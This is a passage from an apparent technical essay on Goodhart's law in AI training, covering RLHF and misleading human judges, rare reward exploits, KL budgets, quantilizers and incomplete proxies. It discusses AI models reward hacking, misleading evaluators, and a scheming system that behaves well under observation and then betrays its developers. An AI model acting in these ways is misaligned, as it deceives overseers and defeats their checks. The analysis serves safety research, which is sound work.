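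The best-known experiment on human judges is disputed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a model's answers to reading questions and ten minutes to check its programs. After RLHF, the checkers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points but correctness barely rose, so they were falsely assured of a gain that was close to zero. In one setting, the share of wrong answers they accepted went from 41 to 65 per cent. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that much of the result may be due to major bugs that made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claim, although they don't dispute that optimizing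 for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Developers can also avoid open-ended judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that try to fix one known failure at a time, such as sycophancy. Each fix is evaluated on benchmarks chosen in advance. A benchmark is still a proxy, but a persuasive write-up can't raise its score. This approach is limited to failures that somebody already knows how to test for.

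### Rare outputs that samples miss

Reading a model's outputs may not expose a worthless score because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, their optimized policies match the base policy nearly all the time. With the Pareto numbers used earlier, their construction gives one output in 10,000 a score above a million. A developer who reads 1,000 outputs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing none of these, and needs to read about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the threshold is a billion, the developer needs to read about 30 million.

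*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, n samples almost always contain no case of it and can't distinguish a probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20. Users, however, draw far more samples than testers do, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn very unlikely events into eventual certainties. An event that occurs once in ten million outputs will occur about a hundred times in a billion.

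The same rarity also hides the high score, because only the rare outputs raise the average in these examples. A sample without any of them has an ordinary average score and gives nobody false confidence. A developer could be fooled if software averaged the scores of millions of outputs while people read a few hundred chosen at random. Reading the highest-scoring outputs would reveal the problem at once if they were visibly worthless. But if the proxy is human approval, those are the outputs that people find most convincing, and reading them could make the mistake worse.

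## Errors that are correlated with harm

In the scenarios so far, optimization did not change true utility, and any disaster came from deploying a bad prior. But optimization can also make harmful outputs more common than under the base policy. The proofs above show that independent error cannot cause this, so the cause must be a dependence between error and true utility.

### The covariance condition

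Let λ = 1/β again be the strength of the tilt. If λ rises by a tiny amount δ, the probability of each output changes by a proportion δ·(U − E[U]). Outputs that score above the current average become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying each change by the output's V and adding them up gives the rate at which average true utility changes:

dE[V]/dλ = Cov(V, U) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X).

These variances and covariances refer to the tilted policy at that λ, so they can change as optimization proceeds.

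When the error X is independent of true utility V, the gain in average V equals Var(V). When they are related, the gain also includes Cov(V, X), which can be positive or negative. Average V falls only while Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V), meaning each extra point of V goes, on average, with a drop of more than one point in X.

A proxy can overrate bad outputs and still be harmless. If the error is −V/2, for example, the worst outputs get the largest undeserved bonus, but the proxy equals V/2 and still ranks every output correctly. The conditions for optimization to lower the true value V are quite demanding. The error has to raise a bad output's score by more than its low value reduces it, and the error has to vary more than V does.

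### Why normal distributions cannot turn harmful

If V and X are jointly normal, tilting shifts their averages but leaves their variances and covariance unchanged. Average V therefore moves by λ·(Var(V) + Cov(V, X)), a constant rate in λ, so it either rises or falls without limit as λ grows.

If true utility falls under optimization, it was already negatively correlated with the proxy beforehand. Suppose true utility V has variance 1, the proxy's error X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. V then falls by 0.5 for each unit of λ, but the correlation between score and true utility in the base policy is −0.35, which a developer with reliable quality judgements for a hundred outputs would probably notice.

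Majka and El-Mhamdi study the same case when outputs are selected by a threshold on the proxy. They find that the average goal among outputs whose proxy exceeds m is about m·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance. They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive and so rules out harm.

They also report that a negative covariance improves the average goal. This is true at a fixed threshold, but a negative covariance also narrows the spread of the proxy, which makes the same threshold harder to reach. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, moving c from 0 to −0.3 raises the gain per point of threshold from 0.67 to 0.78, but reduces the gain at a fixed KL divergence by about a tenth.

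Optimizing a proxy that starts out well correlated with V can therefore do harm only if the relationship changes at unusual outputs. Models that assume normal distributions leave out this possibility.

### A rare exploit with light tails

Suppose that V and X are independent standard normal variables in 9,999 of every 10,000 outputs of the base policy. The remaining output is an exploit with V = −20 and X = 30, so it scores 10. None of these variables has a heavy tail. The correlation between score and true utility is 0.68, compared with 0.71 without the exploit.

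After tilting, the exploit makes up a share w of outputs, with odds w/(1 − w) = exp(10λ − λ²)/9,999. The ordinary outputs have an average V of λ, so the overall average is (1 − w)·λ − 20w.

| λ | Exploit's share | Average score | Average V | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.07% | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.46% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 2.7% | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
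| 0.8 | 14% | 2.74 | −2.03 | 1.41 |
| 1.0 | 45% | 5.58 | −8.40 | 3.99 |
| 2.0 | 99.9% | 9.99 | −19.98 | 9.20 |

Average V peaks at 0.31 near λ = 0.42 and falls below zero near λ = 0.61, while the score rises throughout. Var(V) and Cov(V, X) are 1.04 and −0.06 in the base policy, 3.2 and −3.2 at the peak, and about 110 and −151 at λ = 1. Nearly all of the variance and covariance at λ = 1 comes from the gap between the exploit and everything else.

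Selecting by threshold gives the same pattern. Outputs that score at least 3 have an average V of 1.6, and those that score at least 5 average −4.8.

Making the exploit rarer delays the harm but doesn't remove it. If the exploit is one output in 100 million, V peaks at 1.45 near λ = 1.6 and falls below zero near λ = 2. The exploit makes up at least half the outputs at some λ unless it is rarer than about one in 72 billion. That threshold falls steeply as the exploit's score rises, to about one in 10^43 for a score of 20.

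The example is artificial in allowing ordinary outputs, in principle, to score more than 10. Fewer than one in a trillion does, but at around 59 nats of divergence ordinary outputs become the majority again and V rises back above zero. A real system has finitely many outputs, and very strong optimization ends at whichever one scores highest, so V does not recover if that output is harmful.

In a slightly different example, true utility never recovers, even with unbounded outputs. Let V be standard normal and let the error be zero unless V is below −3, in which case it is 3|V|. An output with V = −4 scores 8. The correlation between score and true utility is 0.94, since only about one output in 740 has any error. Outputs that score at least 2 have an average V of 2.06, but the average is −3.3 at a threshold of 6 and −5.2 at 10, and it keeps falling without limit as the threshold rises. It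 also goes to minus infinity under exponential tilting.

This example satisfies every condition in the formal statement of Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, according to which V grows without limit. The theorem therefore also requires independence, which the statement omits. The example also limits a claim by Majka and El-Mhamdi that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and error are both light-tailed. They prove this only for jointly normal variables, and it does not hold in general.

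Heavy tails are thus not necessary for harm. They are not sufficient either, because independent error cannot push V below its starting level, however heavy its tail is. Whether V rises or falls depends on what the highest-scoring outputs are like.

### Evaluators that are right on average

If an evaluator is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero among outputs of any given quality, then Cov(V, X) = 0 in the base policy, and the first small amount of tilting always raises V. Unbiasedness does not guarantee that further tilting is safe.

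In the footnote example from Kwa and colleagues described earlier, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This evaluator is strictly more accurate than one with independent error of the same size, since it judges all exceptional outputs perfectly. Yet among outputs that score at least 10, V averages about 0.57, compared with 2.09 under independent error. Light-tailed independent error gives large gains partly because the evaluator overrates excellent outputs as often as mediocre ones. That equality seems fragile, and Kwa and colleagues write that the intuitively obvious ways of weakening the independence assumption make the theorem false.

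The gain in that example is capped, but V does not fall below its starting value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to construct an unbiased evaluator under which the average V of selected outputs goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises. In the solution in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, bad outputs receive a large positive or a large negative error with equal odds, and the size of the error grows quickly as V falls. Outputs with negative errors never pass the threshold, so the only bad outputs selected are overrated ones. The method works for any distribution of V that has a finite mean and no lower limit.

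Randomizing the sign of the error also makes the last example of the previous section unbiased. When V is below −3, let the error be 3|V| or −3|V| with equal probability. Outputs that score at least 3 then have an average V of 1.09, but the average is again −3.3 for those that score at least 6 and −5.2 for those that score at least 10. An evaluator can therefore be unbiased at every level of quality, have light-tailed errors and correlate well with true utility, yet still lead a strong optimizer to the worst outputs available.

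In these constructions the errors grow as outputs get worse, and a follow-up exercise in the post asks for the same result when the variance of the error is bounded. The worst-case theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, mentioned earlier, provides such a construction. Their goal is never positive and averages −1, and lower values are exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, but its density falls more slowly for worse outputs, like x^(−5) when the goal is 0 and x^(−4.1) when it is −9, approaching x^(−4) for the very worst.

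The average value of the goal goes to minus infinity, but very slowly, by a rough calculation like the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. At a threshold a million times the scale of the error, the average is between −3 and −4, and reaching −10 takes a threshold of around 10^45 times that scale. "Infinitely harmful" is therefore correct for the limit but is not a useful description of any amount of optimization that a developer could apply. The light-tailed examples above are much worse in practice, because in them a large score nearly always means a bad output.

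Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where the goal falls toward its minimum of zero. The goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error follows a power law and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. If the error's density falls like x^(−3), the goal and the proxy still have a positive covariance of 1/3 before selection. When the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, the goal averages about 1/m², so at a threshold of 30 it drops from 1 to about 0.001.

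They stress that a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, which seems to reverse the usual lesson about heavy tails. Most of that effect comes from measuring optimization by the threshold, because fewer outputs pass a given threshold when the tail is lighter. If we instead select the top fraction α of outputs, the formulas give an average goal of about α once selection is strict enough, whatever the exponent. The rest of the fall comes from the dependence between goal and error.

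### Proxies that leave the domain they were built for

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the independence assumption. The reviewer argued that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that tracks true utility well in the ordinary domain where it was chosen may be unrelated or even opposed to it elsewhere. For example, smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more inanimate replicas of people than people. Likewise, a clever human expert usually judges an alignment proposal well, unless the proposal contains superhumanly skilful manipulation. The reviewer did not expect such effects to behave like independent noise at all.

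The reviewer's examples are cases of extremal Goodhart, while the theorems about independent error concern regressional Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* divides extremal failures into two forms.

The first is *model insufficiency*, in which people learn an approximate relationship from ordinary cases and optimization moves to cases where the approximation is bad. Suppose slightly longer answers are better and much longer answers are worse. Let s be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let V = s − s²/10. A developer who sees only ordinary answers might use s as the proxy, and its correlation with V would be 0.99. After tilting, average V is λ − (λ² + 1)/10. It starts at −0.1, peaks at 2.4 when λ = 5, returns to its starting level at λ = 10 and then falls without limit. The proxy fails because V is nearly linear in s for ordinary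 answers but not for much longer ones, even though the example has no exploit and the base policy has no class of obviously bad outputs.

Getting there takes a lot of optimization, however. The peak comes at 12.5 nats and the return to the starting level at 50, when answers are ten standard deviations longer than usual. A KL penalty would protect a developer well against this kind of error, but less well against the exploit in the table, which pushes V below zero at about half a nat.

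The second form is a *change in regime*, in which the measure relates to the goal differently above some value than below it. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low beyond its design tolerance. Another is the rare exploit, because scores above about 5.3 come mostly from the exploit, and an exploit's true utility is 30 points below its score.

Under the covariance condition, moving to a new domain where the proxy is unrelated to V causes harm only if outcomes there are worse on average than those the policy left behind. When outputs fall into two domains, Cov(V, U) is the average of the covariances inside each domain, plus w(1 − w) times the gap in average V times the gap in average U, where w is the share of outputs in the new domain. If the proxy is unrelated to V in the new domain, further optimization there again produces zero true gain, so any harm comes from the move itself.

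The reviewer's examples probably meet this condition. A world full of smiling replicas and few people is much worse than the present one, and a manipulative proposal is worse than a useless one if it persuades people to do something dangerous. But both comparisons depend on a judgement about V in the new domain, which cannot be derived from a theorem about tails. The base policy must also give such outputs nonzero probability, because tilting multiplies probabilities and leaves zero at zero. A weak system may be unable to write a proposal that manipulates experts, so the worry grows with the base policy's ability.

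Kwa and colleagues also doubt that independence holds in practice. They suspect that policies optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable by the true standard, and they use this to explain experiments in which utility declines even though the reward seems light-tailed. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors run in directions unrelated to human preferences. Such errors would keep Cov(V, X) near zero as optimization proceeds, which is a stronger requirement than keeping it near zero in the base policy.

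### Causes that the policy cannot change

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, conclude that learning from data with a causal structure, without taking that structure into account, pulls the proxy away from the true goal. They distinguish the familiar case of a confounding factor, a new structure they call "mirror confounding", and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. These structures might explain how a dependence between error and goal arises, whereas the papers about tails simply assume or exclude such a dependence.

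*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* explains why confounding matters. If a hidden factor raises both the measure and the goal, the two will be correlated, but changing the measure in another way will not affect the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades does not increase what they have learned.

A small example connects this to the covariance condition. Let C be how easy a user's question is and A be how much flattery the answer contains. Suppose that true utility is V = C − A/2, the score is U = C + A, and in the base policy C has a standard deviation of 1 and A has a standard deviation of 0.1. Across all questions and answers, the correlation between the score and true utility is 0.99. But a language model cannot choose its users' questions, so it can change only A. For any given question, more flattery raises the score and lowers V, so every step of optimization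 lowers V. With a budget of 5 nats, the score rises by 0.32 and V falls by 0.16.

For a chatbot, the covariance that matters is therefore the one across different answers to the same question, averaged over questions. It can be negative even when the correlation over a mixed set of questions and answers is close to 1. The earlier conclusion that normally distributed errors give a visible warning therefore holds only for a developer who compares answers to the same question.

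## Adversarial error and rare disasters under a small divergence budget

The rare exploit described earlier needed about half a nat of divergence to push average true utility below its starting level. A developer might hope that a tight enough divergence budget would prevent serious harm, whatever the proxy rewards. To test this, suppose the proxy's error is the worst possible, so that the optimized policy does as much damage as its budget allows.

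### How far average utility can fall

The proof of Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues limits the gain from a small divergence, but it doesn't limit the loss, because it finds only the highest average V that a budget allows. The theorem states that average V returns to its starting level as the divergence shrinks, apparently from either side. This is false for some V that the paper counts as light-tailed, because its definition of a heavy tail covers only large positive values. Such a V can have a heavy tail of losses, and its average can then stay below the starting level however small the divergence becomes. Corollary 1, as noted earlier, claims only the upper limit.

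A limit from below takes a few lines to derive. Let L = −V be the loss relative to the starting level, let Q be the base policy and P any other policy. For any positive λ, let Q_λ be the base policy exponentially tilted toward losses, by the factor exp(λL). Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(P‖Q) = KL(P‖Q_λ) + λ·E_P[L] − ln E_Q[exp(λL)].

Since KL(P‖Q_λ) can't be negative, a policy with a budget of d nats must satisfy

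E_P[L] ≤ (d + ln E_Q[exp(λL)]) / λ.

Every λ gives a valid limit, so we can use the tightest. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the logarithm equals λ²σ²/2, the best choice is λ = √(2d)/σ, and average utility can fall by at most σ√(2d). A policy that shifts the whole distribution of V down by that amount has a divergence of exactly d nats, so the limit can't be improved. The limit is 0.45σ at a tenth of a nat and 0.14σ at a hundredth. If losses instead follow an exponential distribution with standard deviation 1, the average loss can rise by 0.52 at a tenth of a nat and 2.1 at one nat, compared with 0.45 and 1.4 for a normal distribution.

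The argument works whenever E_Q[exp(λL)] is finite for some positive λ, which is essentially what it means for V to have a light lower tail. The permitted fall in average V then shrinks to zero with the budget. If the lower tail is heavy, E_Q[exp(λL)] is infinite for every positive λ and the inequality gives no bound. Theorem 1 applied to −V then shows that no bound exists, because policies arbitrarily close to the base policy can have arbitrarily low average true utility. With the Pareto tail of index 3 used earlier, now applied to losses, 0.003 nats is enough to lower average V by 150.

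Kwa and colleagues assume that V is light-tailed, but they mention a case where that seems wrong. For an agent that trades stocks, profit is close to the true goal, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. A tight KL budget would not protect the agent's owner from a small chance of an enormous loss.

### A one-in-a-million disaster

A light lower tail is weaker protection than it sounds. Suppose that the base policy causes some disaster with probability p₀, and that the optimized policy causes it with probability p and otherwise behaves the same. The divergence is then

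KL = p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

For p₀ equal to one in a million and p = 0.012, the first term is 0.113 and the second is −0.012, so the total is about 0.1 nats. A budget of 0.1 nats therefore lets a policy raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 1.2 per cent, and a budget of one nat lets it reach about 9.5 per cent. Making the disaster much rarer to begin with lowers these probabilities only modestly, because the formula depends on the logarithm of p₀. If p₀ is one in a billion, the same budgets allow 0.7 and 5.9 per cent.

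Now suppose the disaster has a true utility of −10,000 and every other outcome has a true utility of zero. The average loss under the base policy is 0.01, and a divergence of a tenth of a nat can raise it to about 119. This is possible even though V has a lowest possible value and therefore a light lower tail. The standard deviation of V is 10, so the formula for normal distributions would give a fall of at most 4.5. The permitted loss approaches zero as the budget does, but it gets close only when the budget is about as small as the disaster's probability. Even a millionth of a nat lets the disaster become e (about 2.7) times as likely.

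If an outcome is rare enough under the base model, a small divergence budget does prevent a policy from producing it often. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that a reward model scores highly, and the best string they found had a probability of about e^(−1340) under their base model. A policy that produced this string one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model. But any single long text has a tiny probability, and a disaster could usually be brought about by many different texts, whose combined probability can be much higher.

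All these figures describe what a budget permits. The proxy must also reward the disaster, and by a wide margin. Suppose that ordinary outputs have standard normal scores and that an exact optimizer has a tenth of a nat to use:

| Score of the disaster | Its probability after optimization (before: one in a million) |
|---|---|
| 0, the same as an average output | 0.9 in a million |
| 10 | 79 in a million |
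| 20 | 0.28% |
| 30 | 0.7% |
| No limit | 1.2% |

A disaster that scores like an average output becomes slightly rarer, since the optimizer favours better-scoring outputs. A disaster has to outscore everything else by dozens of standard deviations to come near the worst case, but a smaller lead can still cause harm. A disaster with a score of 10 and a utility loss of 10,000 lowers average utility by 0.79, while ordinary outputs could add at most 0.45 within the same budget.

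### Quantilizers

A different restriction on the policy protects much better against the same event. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*. It ranks the actions of a base policy by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests using a base policy of actions a human might take, weighted by how likely the human is to take them.

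A q-quantilizer makes each action in the top fraction q of its base policy 1/q times as likely and never takes the rest. If each action does some hidden amount of harm, possibly zero but never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. The proof doesn't depend on which actions are harmful, so the limit holds even if an adversary assigns the harms after seeing which actions the quantilizer prefers. Expected harm is at most 10 times the base policy's for a 0.1-quantilizer and at most 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

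Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee scores higher. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely, an adversary could put the whole cost on that action and break the guarantee. Within that limit, a policy scores highest by raising the probability of the best-scoring actions as far as allowed and dropping the others.

The table compares the highest probability that a disaster can reach under each kind of limit.

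| Limit on the policy | Disaster starts at one in a million | Disaster starts at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| KL budget of 2.3 nats | 20% | 13% |
| 0.1-quantilizer (KL of 2.3 nats) | one in 100,000 | one in 100 million |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |
| 0.01-quantilizer (KL of 4.6 nats) | one in 10,000 | one in 10 million |

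A 0.1-quantilizer is 2.3 nats from its base policy, since every action it takes has become ten times as likely and ln 10 is 2.3. A different policy at the same distance could cause the disaster a fifth of the time. The quantilizer does better because it limits the largest ratio between new and old probabilities. (The chi-squared penalty in *Correlated Proxies* also charges more for large ratios than KL does.)

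Some ordinary methods limit the ratio too. Drawing N samples and keeping the one with the highest score makes no output more than N times as likely, because the method can only choose an output that was sampled. With a bounded score and a fixed penalty coefficient β, exponential tilting can't raise any probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β), where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If scores range from −1 to 1 and β = 1, that factor is about 7.4.

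Quantilizers also keep part of the true gain when the error is heavy-tailed but independent of V. In the earlier example, where V is 1 or −1 and the error is Pareto with index 3, the top tenth of outputs has an average V of 0.81, the top hundredth 0.54 and the top ten-thousandth 0.14. The developer decides in advance how extreme the selection will be by choosing q.

### Where the guarantee fails

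Taylor's theorem limits a quantilizer's expected harm to a multiple of the base policy's, which is reassuring only if the base policy does little harm. If one in a hundred of the base policy's actions is harmful, a 0.01-quantilizer may take only harmful actions, because the hundredth it selects from could be exactly those. Whether zero true gain could itself be a catastrophe depended on the same premise about the prior.

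*Another view of quantilizers*, a later post by Taylor, assumes that the score overestimates true utility by at most k on average under the base policy, and that an adversary chooses where the overestimates fall. The best worst-case policy is then either a quantilizer or doing nothing. The quantilizer's guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, minus k/q. With standard normal scores and k = 0.01, using the top tenth guarantees 1.66, the top 2.6 per cent guarantees about 1.94, which is the maximum, and the top thousandth guarantees only −6.6. If k is 1, no choice of q guarantees a positive result, so the agent should do nothing.

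*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee depends on hidden costs never being negative, meaning that the score never understates true utility. Suppose the score understates true utility by 1 for nine outputs in ten and overstates it by 9 for the remaining tenth, which score highest. The errors average zero, so the base policy's average score equals its average true utility. But a 0.1-quantilizer selects only the overstated outputs, and its true utility is 9 below its score. If the score can understate some outputs without limit, it can overstate others without limit while the errors still average zero. Carey proves that any policy that differs from the base policy may then do unboundedly badly. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer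 could then keep most of the harm in the base policy and lose the benefits that balanced it.

MIRI also mentions the problem of repeated decisions. If a disaster takes six separate steps, and the base policy takes each one independently one time in ten, it has a one-in-a-million chance of taking all six. An agent that picks from the top tenth at every step could take all six every time if each scored well. To keep the limit of 1/q, the agent has to rank whole sequences of actions. For a language model, that means ranking complete answers, since applying the rule to each token separately would give almost no protection over a few hundred tokens.

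Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, whereas the real aim was for it to stay up and travel. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They did better on the real aim than reinforcement learning agents trained on the flawed score, which gamed it in all three games. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better at hopping than an agent that imitated all the demonstrations, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The experiments suggest that quantilizers avoid the worst results of optimization more reliably than they improve on the people they copy.

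### Searches that find errors and agents that cause them

Proofs of guarantees assume a worst-case error, which doesn't require anyone to want a bad outcome. Real errors can still come close to the worst case, either because a strong search finds them or because someone with other aims produces them.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's Curse" for cases where an agent searches among options for the best one. It combines Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency for the option that looks best to be one whose value was overestimated. *Goodhart's Curse*, an online entry on the term, gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have normal errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that takes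 the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about 90 per cent of the time and average about −$17, compared with −$5 for picking at random.

The harm arises without an adversary because, as in the earlier examples of unbiased evaluators, the errors vary most for the worst actions. The entry argues that a more capable system would suffer more from this, because it searches more options and can exploit smaller flaws. Without trying to cheat its designers, the system would look for very high scores, which are unusually common where the score is wrong.

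According to the entry, nobody has yet written out the exact conditions convincingly either. Its example is two positively correlated normal variables, where choosing the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other. This fits the covariance condition, under which optimization causes no reversal for normal distributions. The curse is better read as a warning about where a search will look, since it doesn't prove what the search must find.

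In adversarial Goodhart, the fourth type in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, an agent with its own goals causes the measure to fail. In one of the paper's models, a regulator selects on a measure equal to the regulator's goal plus an unrelated factor X. The agent knows this and first selects for high values of its own goal multiplied by X.

Suppose that X and the agent's goal are each 1 or −1 with equal odds, and that the regulator's goal is standard normal. The agent keeps only the cases where X equals its own goal, which still averages zero. The regulator then keeps the cases that measure at least 2. Nearly all of these have X = 1, so the regulator unknowingly raises the average of the agent's goal to 0.98. In this version the regulator's own goal is the same as it would have been without the agent, so the harm depends on whether the regulator would have objected to what the agent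 wanted.

The paper's other adversarial cases involve incentives. It calls them cobra effects, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred them for the reward. The scheme supposedly left India with more cobras than before, so it would have done harm as well as wasted money.

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its base policy, whether errors come from a search or from chance. This limit protects against a hostile agent only if that agent can't influence the base policy. Someone who can make harmful actions common there, for instance by tampering with the demonstrations, raises the expected harm that the quantilizer can multiply.

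### Rare failures and deliberate betrayal

Kwa and his co-authors have warned that the rare extreme outputs of Theorem 1 only superficially resemble a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI system with aims of its own behaves well while it is weak or under observation, then betrays its developers once it expects to succeed. A system planning a coup would need misaligned goals and an understanding of its own situation, and it would act to maximize its chance of success. Their theorems require none of this, and the rate of extreme outputs in their policies is unrelated to the best rate for attempting a coup.

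The difference affects what a developer should check. Enough samples will include one of Theorem 1's extreme outputs, but a scheming system might produce no such output in any number of tests and then act with near certainty when a real opportunity came.

A KL budget wouldn't prevent that either, for a reason unrelated to tails. The KL penalty in RLHF is averaged over the situations in which the policy acts. Suppose a real opportunity to cause harm arises in one situation in a million, and the base policy would take the harmful action there one time in a million. A policy that always takes it diverges by 13.8 nats in that situation, but by only 0.000014 nats on average. A 0.1-quantilizer applied in each situation would limit the action to at most one time in 100,000 when the opportunity arose, provided the base policy was not itself scheming.

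## Omitted values and competition for resources

A proxy that leaves out something people value can do harm even without a hostile agent or an unlucky error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* defends its focus on independent error by citing earlier papers that had already studied this problem.

### A proxy that covers only some features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. More of any feature is better, and each feature has a lower limit. Every feature uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. A designer who can't write down everything that matters gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the features. The machine then changes the world gradually, staying within the resource limit, and raises the proxy as high as it can.

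Their Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lower limit. If one were still above its limit, the machine could lower it slightly without affecting the score and spend the freed budget on a feature in the proxy. The score would rise, so the state could not have been final.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" uses the example of a system that ranks content for users. True utility is the sum of ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can't total more than 100. If the proxy contains only ad revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The paper reports that every other pair of features also ends in a loss. With lower limits of zero and equal weights, the system ends with about 7.1 each of ad revenue and engagement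 and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Equal amounts of all four would have given 20.

### The compactness theorem

Theorem 1 doesn't show that the final state is bad, since people might barely notice when the missing features reach their lower limits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for the condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy must end badly. Their condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a true utility of at least u, ignoring the lower limits. This set must be *compact* for every u, meaning that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Anyone who keeps changing the state in one direction will then eventually violate the resource constraint or bring true utility below u.

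Theorem 2 shows that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee of failure. For every u, every incomplete proxy and every feature missing from it, true utility ends at or below u, provided that the missing feature's lower limit is low enough. A compact set contains a state that maximizes the proxy within that set. From there, the machine can lower the missing feature a little more and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. The resulting state scores higher on the proxy than any state in the set, so a machine that maximizes the proxy must end up outside the set, where true utility is below u.

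When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. The condition holds if true utility and cost are both sums of separate contributions from each feature, each feature always costs at least some minimum amount per unit, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as the feature grows.

### A worked example

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming), Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. Neth's example has two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility V is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the budget requires 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state within the budget has both features at about 3.32, so V is about 6.64.

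Suppose the proxy is x alone, because nobody can measure beauty. The machine ends with y at zero and x at 4.25, the value at which 2^x equals 19. The table shows the path from two starting points, assuming that the machine does not change y until the budget runs out.

| Starting state (x, y) | V at the start | Highest V on the way | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6.00, at (4, 2) | 4.25 |
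| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25 |

In both cases the machine misses the best outcome and V falls from a peak, but only the world that started at (3, 3) ends up worse off than it began. Compactness holds in this example, so it isn't enough to guarantee harm relative to the start. The theorem covers only lower limits that are low enough, and here a limit of zero is too high for the world that started at (2, 2) to end up worse off. If beauty could fall to −2, V would end at 2.3, and if it could fall to −10, V would end at −5.7. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 adds only 0.07 points of happiness, but the machine would still do it because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

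The real lower limit has to be assessed separately for each feature. For example, the amount of oxygen in the air can't fall below zero, but a fall to zero would kill everyone.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any true utility that has a worst possible value. If no state can be worse than some level u, then every state within the resource limit is at least as good as u, and these states stretch to infinity if one ignores the lower limits. But proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Replacing V with 1/(1 + e^(−x−y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order, does not change the machine's behavior, and the world that started at (3, 3) still ends up worse.

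### Harm relative to the status quo

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions about how much the omitted features matter. The first, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lower limit. Theorem 1 shows that under this condition, a machine that maximizes the proxy does not reach the best outcome. It may still improve on the starting state, as it does when it starts from (2, 2), where Minimal Balance holds.

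*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires that some omitted feature is above its lower limit today, and that today's world is better than any feasible one in which that feature is at its lower limit. With Theorem 1, it implies that the machine eventually makes the world worse than it is now. The condition holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, because V is at most 4.25 in any feasible state without beauty. It fails at (2, 2), where V is 4.

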